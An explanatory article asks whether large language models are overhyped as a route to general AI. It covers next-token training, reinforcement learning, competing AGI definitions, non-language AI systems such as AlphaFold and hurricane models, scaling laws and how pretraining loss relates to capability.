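# Are large language models overhyped as a path to general AI?

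## How large language models work and what general AI means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and, in most products, then trained to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT and Claude both run on LLMs. General AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly means AI that can do or learn the full range of mental tasks that people can. Since 2022, LLM developers and many commentators have presented LLMs as the main path to it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's Claude models. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Well-known researchers still call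 LLMs the wrong path. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, holds that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant general AI had arrived.

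People who disagree about this often have different machines in mind, and different ideas of what "general" means.

### Predicting the next token

An LLM reads and produces tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all LLMs use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier positions in the text to the numbers at each position. In "Maria gave Tom the keys because she was leaving", attention can add information from "Maria" to the numbers at "she". A small network then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The adjustable numbers that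 control these calculations are the model's parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets those parameters. The model works through a very large body of text, and at each position it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The training program then nudges the parameters so as to shrink this quantity, the loss:

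L = average over all positions t of −log p(token t | tokens 1, …, t−1)

The term −log p is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalty. In an interview reported by IT之家, LeCun estimated that a typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and that 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet.

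Take the sentence "She put the kettle on the …" and suppose, for simplicity, that the model considers only three next words.

| Next word | Probability | Loss if this word follows (−ln p) | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| table | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| roof | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.02 |

If the text continues with "stove", the loss is 0.51. The correction raises the score for "stove" in proportion to 0.40, the gap between the model's probability and 1, and lowers the scores for "table" and "roof" in proportion to their probabilities, 0.30 and 0.10. If sentences like this one end in "stove" 60% of the time, "table" 30% and "roof" 10%, the model in the table matches those frequencies and has an average loss of 0.90. A more confident model that gave "stove" 0.90 and the other words 0.05 each would average 1.26, and one that gave each word a third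 would average 1.10. No set of probabilities gives a lower average loss than the true frequencies. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for matching what people write, including their errors. The formula doesn't measure truth or usefulness, but a model can lower its loss by learning any regularity that helps it predict the text, from spelling to arithmetic.

The software writes by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. This random draw, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares each probability before rescaling, which lowers "roof" from 10%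 to 2% in the last column.

### What comes after pretraining

A model fresh from pretraining continues documents, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. In instruction training, developers train the model to answer requests by showing it examples paired with good responses, usually with the same −log p formula applied to the response. People or other models then compare alternative responses, and reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes rewarded actions more likely, shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Models increasingly do the judging. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model whose training other models had a significant role in supervising (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

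Reinforcement learning can also work without human preferences when the task is checkable, meaning that a program can test the result automatically and with little compute. Examples are formal proofs and code that comes with tests. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass. Each pass gets a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A common version of the method weights each attempt by its reward minus this average. It makes the tokens in the two passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the tokens in the six failures less likely, with a weight of −0.25. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p over text that people wrote, whereas this training maximises the expected reward over text that the model itself writes, so a solution that no person has written still gets the full reward if it passes.

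This also makes developers less limited by the supply of human text. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that training on data from a model's own interactions, in simulation and in the real world, may get developers past a shortage of high-quality text. But this training needs a way to check the model's results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). That would cover a great deal of work, but much of what people do can't be tested that way.

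Reasoning models are LLMs trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps of computation it can do before producing each token. Writing more tokens allows more steps, and later steps can use the partial results stored in the text.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions and carries out its actions. When the model writes a request to run a search, a program or a proof checker, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The choice of harness can affect performance greatly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results on a test of learning in unfamiliar settings. At its highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward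 only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% with one that also preserved its reasoning between requests, with the same parameters both times. Such scores measure the whole system, and people can reasonably disagree about how much of the credit belongs to the LLM. Marcus gives a good share of the credit for the Riemann proof to Alpöge's guidance, to the proof checker Lean and to mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years.

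LLMs are often said to "only predict the next word." *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) similarly describes them as systems trained to predict subsequent tokens from prior context. That is accurate for pretraining, and trained LLMs still produce output one token at a time. But this format does not limit what a model can do. The probability of any text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. This is true for every process that produces text, including a mathematician writing a proof. Ability depends on where the probabilities come from, and after reinforcement learning they no longer simply estimate what a human author would write next, but also reflect which continuations led to reward.

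The dismissive label "stochastic parrots" dates from 2021, when leading models received little training beyond pretraining. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) used it as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, then had to add a note for readers who had taken it seriously. Sceptics can fairly answer that the later training stages rework a network whose knowledge comes largely from pretraining. Outsiders find it hard to establish how much each stage contributes, because developers publish little about it. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company's report omitted the architecture, the training and the failure rate.

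### What would count as general AI

The best-known definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The term had financial consequences for years, because OpenAI's deal with Microsoft covered pre-AGI technology. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that such a contract requires some way to determine when AGI has arrived. At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether this model qualified. In remarks quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was no longer a contractual trigger. Siegler concluded that the word had become a marketing term. According to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*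 (2026), the principles OpenAI issued that April already put less emphasis on AGI than the old charter.

The charter's wording is more demanding than Brockman's remarks. Testing for "most economically valuable work" would require measuring performance across occupations, and the launch demonstrations that Fried describes, such as a tax-return draft and a circuit-board layout, do not come close to doing that. Marcus in effect applies the "highly autonomous" part of the definition when he objects that a real AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it for months.

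A second approach measures breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues including Marcus, defines general AI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, 4 for visual processing and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

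Only 100% counts as AGI on this scale, so a system that lacks a single ability fails. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on judging AGI claims, accepts that verdict for the systems tested in 2025, but notes that the test's designers chose the weights and pass mark themselves rather than deriving them from the underlying theory. The scores are also more than a year old and can't be used to judge Astra. The scale leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a system could do most paid office work and still fail their test because it forgets what it learned last week.

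The third definition concerns learning. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of how many it already has. ARC Prize, which runs the tests that grew out of this idea, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's newest set of games. This is strong evidence that Astra learns those games efficiently, but weaker evidence that it could learn any skill that way. The comparison also depends on what counts as experience. Astra is ahead of most people if only actions taken in a new game count, but its trillions of tokens of pretraining count heavily against it if prior learning is included.

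Some researchers use levels of general AI instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Bakshi describes a 2024 scheme by Morris and colleagues that grades systems by the depth and breadth of their abilities. It placed the leading LLMs of the time at "Emerging AGI", one level below "Competent AGI".

### What "overhyped" can mean

People who call LLMs overhyped may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does little to support the others.

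One claim is that LLMs cannot reach general AI at all, and LeCun comes close to making it. In July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He has a stake in the answer because he raised a reported $1 billion for a company that pursues a different method, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have a stake in theirs. His narrower claim, about training on text *alone*, does not cover every current product, since Hendrycks and colleagues could test GPT-5 on images and sound as well as text. Bakshi claims that scaling (more parameters, data and computation) cannot produce AGI by itself, which leaves open the possibility that an LLM with something important added could get there. The failures of present models cannot prove any of these claims, although a single counterexample could refute any of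 them.

Another claim is that LLMs can lead to general AI, but later than promised. Testing this requires predictions that give a date and clearly define success, and few do both. OpenAI expects AI systems to carry out a significant portion of its research by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, but that forecast doesn't specify how much research counts as significant. Genewein and colleagues treat general AI as a target for the next decade, but allow that it may take longer than a few years and that current methods may reach their limits by 2030. Forecasts have also missed in the other direction. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

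The remaining claim is that the products on sale today do less than their makers say. Marcus argues that current AI is still not trustworthy enough for many uses, nor profitable enough to justify the investment in it. He could be right about both even if LLMs eventually lead to general AI, and better products would not show that LeCun is wrong. Company accounts and error rates in ordinary use can test Marcus's claims about today's products, but they cannot show whether the ability that produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis extends to work that no program can check.

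## Kinds of AI that are not language models

All three claims are about LLMs, and someone can accept any of them without doubting AI in general. LeCun favours a different kind of neural network, JEPA, which learns to predict abstract descriptions of a scene instead of words. AI has been a research field since the 1950s, and many of its methods produce no text. In everyday speech, "AI" often means ChatGPT and its rivals, and people then use evidence about one kind of system to argue about another.

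| Family | What goes in | What comes out | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and planning | A starting position, the allowed moves and a goal | A sequence of moves | Nothing, in the basic form |
| Symbolic systems | Statements in a formal language | A deduction, or a verdict on a proof | Nothing, because people write the rules |
| Self-play reinforcement learning | A game position | A move | Games the system plays against itself |
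| Protein-structure prediction | A protein's sequence of amino acids | The positions of its atoms in space | About 170,000 structures measured in laboratories |
| Image and video generators | A description and random noise | A picture or clip | Captioned pictures and videos |
| Recommendation | A person's past clicks and purchases | A ranked list of items | What earlier users chose |
| Fraud detection | The details of a payment | A probability of fraud | Past payments marked honest or fraudulent |
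| Weather prediction | Two recent states of the atmosphere | The state six hours later | Decades of weather records |

### How the other families work

A route planner treats each junction as a position and each road as a move, and the standard search algorithms always find the shortest route if the map is right. A chess program can't examine every possible continuation, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its engineers had written most of the scoring rules by hand, with help from grandmasters.

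Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols and rules. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) lists examples ranging from formal logic to regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to find text. Proof checkers such as Lean are also symbolic AI. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how Lean works. To prove "if P and Q, then Q and P", a user writes a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. A small program called the kernel checks that the function has that form. It gives the same result every time, regardless of any text accompanying the proof. With similar checkers, mathematicians have verified the four-colour theorem and computer scientists have verified a compiler, though both projects took experts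 a great deal of work.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, combined search with neural networks. The networks learned first from the games of strong human players and then from self-play. AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, started from the rules alone and reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. For each position its network produces a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search then repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

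Q + c · π · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result the search has found for that move so far, π is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. A move with a Q of 0.60, a π of 0.50 and 80 tries comes to 0.66. A move with a Q of 0.50, a π of 0.30 and only 9 tries comes to 0.80, so the search looks at the neglected move next. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search tried most, and its estimates towards the actual results of the games, so later searches start from better guesses. As Hubert and colleagues note, related systems have since found faster algorithms for sorting and for multiplying matrices.

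AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the shape into which a protein folds, but it cannot answer a question in English. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply, but measuring its shape can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to change together over evolution probably sit close together in the folded protein. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a blind test whose organisers hold back newly measured structures. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

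Many image and video generators use a technique called diffusion. Developers add random noise to pictures and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's description. Since 2022 these systems have progressed from often clumsy illustrations to photorealistic clips with sound. DeepMind's earlier weather model GenCast also used diffusion to produce its forecasts, as Alet, Price and colleagues explain in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025).

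Recommendation and fraud models get much less attention, although most people encounter them every day. A recommender estimates how likely a user is to click on, watch or buy each item and shows the highest-scoring ones. A YouTube executive said in 2018 that more than 70% of the time people spent watching videos on the site came from recommendations. Many fraud models consist of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the card has ever been used in this country, and the model adds up the results in a fraction of a second, before the payment goes through.

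### A hurricane model beside an LLM

AI weather models broadly resemble LLMs, though the details are very different. The Miami Herald's 2025 article *'Big leap forward'* explained that an LLM predicts the next word and an AI weather model predicts what global weather patterns will do next.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, starts from the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart. Each state covers the globe with about a million grid points, 28 km apart at the equator. Every point has values for temperature, humidity, wind and other quantities at 13 levels of the atmosphere, and a few more for the surface. That makes more than 85 million numbers per state. The network computes the state six hours later, then uses its own result as input for the next step, and sixty steps make a 15-day forecast. With X₁ for the weather after one step, X₂ after two and so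 on, Alet and colleagues write the probability of a whole forecast as

p(X₁, X₂, … | X₀, X₋₁) = p(X₁ | X₀, X₋₁) × p(X₂ | X₁, X₀) × …

An LLM's probability for a text is also a product of factors, one for each token. But each factor in the weather model covers the whole planet's weather and depends only on the two previous states, whereas an LLM can use many thousands of earlier tokens.

The model's training data and output are numbers, not prose. It was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper on the model, lists the outputs for each storm as its position, strongest sustained wind, lowest pressure, and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots reach in each quarter of the storm.

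The hurricane model feeds 32 random numbers into its layers, and each new set gives a different, complete forecast. It works this way because nobody could list every possible state of the world's weather and give each one a probability, as an LLM does with tokens. DeepMind uses four separately trained networks and in 2026 has produced 1,000 forecasts for each storm. If hurricane-force winds reach a town in 300 of them, the forecast probability of those winds there is 30%.

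The scoring differs most of all. In training, the program makes two forecasts of each quantity, x and x′, and compares them with the value y in the weather record:

score = ½(|x − y| + |x′ − y|) − ½|x − x′|

A lower score is better. Suppose the wind turns out to be 100 knots. Forecasts of 80 and 90 knots score 15 − 5 = 10, and forecasts of 90 and 110 score 10 − 10 = 0. The score is the distance from the truth to the nearer forecast when both fall on the same side of it, and zero when they fall on opposite sides. The network can't get a low average score by scattering its forecasts widely, because both would then often land far from the truth on the same side. The average score is lowest when the spread of the forecasts matches the real uncertainty.

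Unlike a weather model, an LLM in pretraining gets no credit for a near miss, and it learns to predict what somebody wrote, whether or not it is true. The weather model learns to predict a careful estimate of what the atmosphere did, and anyone can check a five-day forecast five days later. Weather networks are also smaller than LLMs. Those in the 2025 paper by Alet and colleagues have about 180 million parameters each, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total.

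According to Google DeepMind, the model's three-day forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024, the *Nature* paper's test years, were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Some of the comparisons give the AI model an advantage because they set the average of many forecasts against another model's single forecast, and averaging cancels random errors, as Alet and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's supplement.

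The model's record on live forecasts in 2026 is more convincing. Up to 6 September, its forecasts of storm tracks beat the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center by as much as 30% at five days, according to the meteorologist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). It only matched the center on storm strength, where the best tool was HCCA, which blends several models and corrects their biases. Lowry's figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so this is not a fully independent check. In October the model forecast from the start that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall on the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). The storm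 came ashore near Destin, on the Panhandle.

Forecasters need stable predictions as well as accurate ones, because officials can't plan an evacuation around a track that swings every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the lowest track error overall, but its predicted track shifted far more than the official forecast's, and Franklin thought the human forecasters had settled on the right track sooner. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists decide which to trust and how to blend them (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, eNCA, 2026).

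### Misplaced credit and misplaced blame

AlphaFold and WeatherNext are not language models, so AlphaFold's Nobel Prize and WeatherNext's storm tracks are not evidence that LLMs lead to general AI. People who call all of these systems "AI" can easily mistake such successes for evidence about LLMs. For example, a page from the Florida Museum introduces the hurricane model with "Instead of answering homework questions, AI is tracking hurricanes", which reads as if the same program did both.

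Confusing language models with other kinds of AI can affect decisions in climate policy. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report from February 2026, Joshi examined 154 claims, from companies including Google and Microsoft, that AI will bring a net benefit for the climate. According to Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026), 74% of the claims were unproven. Joshi found no case in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. The Green Web Foundation's 2026 release on the report explains that the claims blurred generative AI with "traditional" AI that uses far less energy, such as machine learning that forecasts wind patterns. Campaign groups backed the report, and a review of 154 claims can't rule out a benefit that none of them mentioned. The objection to the blurring still holds, because the benefits of wind forecasting are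 not evidence that chatbots justify their electricity use.

Weather models also share the blame for AI's energy use, though they probably add little to it. The AFP report that eNCA carried opens with the criticism that AI's data centres use too much energy, then presents better hurricane forecasts as a benefit to weigh against that. WeatherNext produces a 15-day forecast in about a minute on a single TPU, Google's own AI chip, and each of the four networks in the 2025 paper took 490 chip-days to train. Even 1,000 forecasts per storm can hardly account for much of the growth in data centres.

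People may also wrongly expect every AI system to invent facts as chatbots do. The Miami Herald evidently foresaw this kind of confusion, since it told readers that forecasters were not simply asking ChatGPT about storms. A hurricane model can't invent a court case, because it doesn't produce statements about court cases, but it has other faults. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report that AI weather models persistently underestimate how strong storms are. According to Local 10, the model from their own institution, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, predicted strength less accurately than a simple forecast based on past climate averages. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season, though such a correction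 wouldn't stop a chatbot from making up sources.

### Where the families overlap

Researchers often move techniques from one family of AI to another, so a system can use a transformer without being a language model. The hurricane model has 24 transformer layers, which process points on a mesh around the globe instead of words. AlphaFold 2 also relies on attention.

LLMs have also changed, and many can now read images. The software cuts a picture into small patches, a network turns each patch into a list of numbers like those used for text tokens, and later layers process the image and text together. Some chat products also generate pictures token by token instead of relying on diffusion alone. Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning, as AlphaZero did, but AlphaZero started with only the rules of a game, while an LLM starts with a huge body of human writing. Harnesses can also connect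 an LLM to other kinds of AI systems, such as proof checkers.

### Which component does the work?

When journalists credit "AI" with a result, readers can ask what each component of the system contributed and how the result would change without it. Researchers call experiments that remove a component ablations. Anyone can run a crude one by asking a chatbot the same question with web search on and then off.

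The hurricane model contains no LLM, so its forecasts would be the same if chatbots did not exist. It does depend on physics-based models, a fact left out of headlines about AI beating physics. Those models helped to reconstruct the past weather it learned from, and one of them combines the latest observations into the starting state for each forecast. WeatherNext 3, the newer model described in Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Just Rolled Out Its Most Accurate AI Global Weather Model* (2026), learns directly from real-time observations, so it may depend less on physics-based models.

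DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2, which pairs a learned model with a symbolic deduction engine, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand, and each proof took two to three days of computing, far longer than contestants get.

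AlphaProof builds a proof one step at a time. Lean displays the facts established so far and the goals that remain, a neural network suggests next steps, Lean runs them, and a search adapted from AlphaZero selects which path to pursue. Each step deducts one point, so training favours short proofs. The network has 3 billion parameters and was pretrained to predict tokens in code and mathematical text, so it is a language model, though a narrow one that writes Lean code instead of conversation. AlphaProof used Gemini, Google's general-purpose LLM, for other tasks.

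The percentages in this table are shares of 258 past Olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved.

| Component | Its job | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | Runs each step and checks the finished proof | Training has no reliable reward, and nothing guarantees the proof |
| Proof network | Suggests steps and estimates how many remain | The search has nothing to try |
| Tree search | Explores many lines of proof | Cutting it from 12 chip-hours to 2 chip-minutes per problem lowers the score from 43.7% to 33.2% |
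| Extra training on variants of the problem | Adapts the network to one hard problem | The score falls from 58.3% to 43.7% |
| Gemini | Turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements for training, writes the variants and proposes answers | About 3,500 problems translated by people remain for the main training |

Only the rows with percentages are measurements. Hubert and colleagues did not publish a run with the search switched off entirely, or one without the training problems Gemini supplied, so the other rows are inferences from how the system works. They found that the finished network solved about 30% of the problems with just 300 search steps, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. Training had therefore moved much of the skill into the network.

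Gemini's contribution is easy to overlook because none of its output appears in the final proofs. Some Olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and Gemini supplied 500 candidate answers for each of these. AlphaProof then quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

Nobody can divide the credit for a system like AlphaProof into percentages, because removing either Lean or the proof network would stop it from working. Supporters of symbolic AI can fairly credit Lean, and supporters of LLMs can fairly credit the network and Gemini. AlphaProof is good evidence of what a language model can do inside a search program with a proof checker, but much weaker evidence of what a chatbot can do alone.

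The result of the test also depends on the date. In 2024 AlphaProof needed a proof checker, Lean, to win silver at the Olympiad. In July 2025 a version of Gemini, an LLM, scored 35 points at that year's Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, working entirely in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

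## The case that language models can lead to general AI

People who expect LLMs to lead to general AI argue mostly from the trend that models have kept improving across a wide range of tasks as they were trained with more text and computation. When one source of progress slowed, developers found others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the many techniques AI developers use harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki calls progress in that process "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI". Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind think the recent pace of progress "might continue without major blockers until at least the end of this decade".

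Some supporters think LLMs will need more than prediction to reach general AI. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) argues that the path to AGI "runs through LLMs, not around them", but that LLMs still need added machinery to check their reasoning, remember commitments and decide when to refuse.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that go into training it. DeepMind researchers published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 models of different sizes:

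L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average pretraining loss per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because text is partly unpredictable. (In the kettle example, even the best possible model averaged 0.90.) A and a determine how much loss comes from too few parameters, and B and b determine how much comes from too little text. The researchers estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

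Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these results for Chinchilla and for two larger models:

| Model | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times the parameters and data | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 100 times the parameters and data | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Increasing both the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) tenfold multiplies the parameter term by 10^−0.34, or 0.46, and the data term by 10^−0.28, or 0.52. The sum of the two terms falls by half, from 0.25 to 0.12, but the total loss falls by only about 6%. This step takes roughly 100 times as much computation, because training computation is proportional to N × D. The next tenfold step takes another hundredfold increase in computation and lowers the loss by half as much. The formula's constants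 are uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, refitted the formula in 2024, and with their constants, the first step lowers the loss by about 0.09 instead of 0.12.

Sceptics emphasise the diminishing returns, while supporters emphasise that developers can predict the loss before they pay for the training. Both read the formula correctly, but they disagree about how much a small drop in loss is worth.

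### Why loss does not predict abilities

Perplexity, Pachocki's preferred measure, is e raised to the power of the loss, L. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of 6.9, which means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.81 gives a perplexity of 6.1, but neither figure measures whether the model can do long division.

Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses among ten digits has a loss of 2.30 on those tokens, and a model that can add has a loss near zero. Learning to add then lowers the average loss by about 0.00023, which is too small to notice on a graph. Slightly better guesses at surnames could lower it by the same amount.

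Steady progress can also look sudden on tasks with many steps. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 82%.

Researchers can match losses to abilities after the abilities appear, but predicting the match is harder. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) includes a table that pairs GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 with fluent conversation. OpenAI measures this score on its own source code, so it isn't comparable with Chinchilla's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

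### What prediction alone leaves out

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models to support a proposal that labs agree on limits based partly on loss, and pass each limit only when they can adequately monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't measure anything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning.

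The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. The last column is Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
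| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warns that labs could easily game such a limit, and that it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

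The size of these gaps is hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like a thermometer's, so a gain of 22 points may not be twice as large as a gain of 11. The reversal between GPT-4.5 and o3 still holds if the index ranks the two models correctly, even if its units are unequal.

Outsiders have tried to estimate how much progress comes from work other than pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading labs' closed models. The share may have been larger at OpenAI, since Mowshowitz reads the company's graph as showing that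 almost all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

Progress in pretraining then resumed. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 through three versions of Claude Sonnet, up to February 2025, and fell to 0.237 with Fable 5.2 in 2026. This drop counts against the view that the flat period proved pretraining was finished. The record still supports part of LeCun's position, because predicting text was clearly not the only thing driving progress. But the rest of the progress came from reinforcement learning applied to LLMs, so it isn't a reason to abandon them.

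### Reasoning, tools and teams

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also taught models to use long written reasoning, so a developer can get better answers from the same parameters by having the model generate more tokens. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

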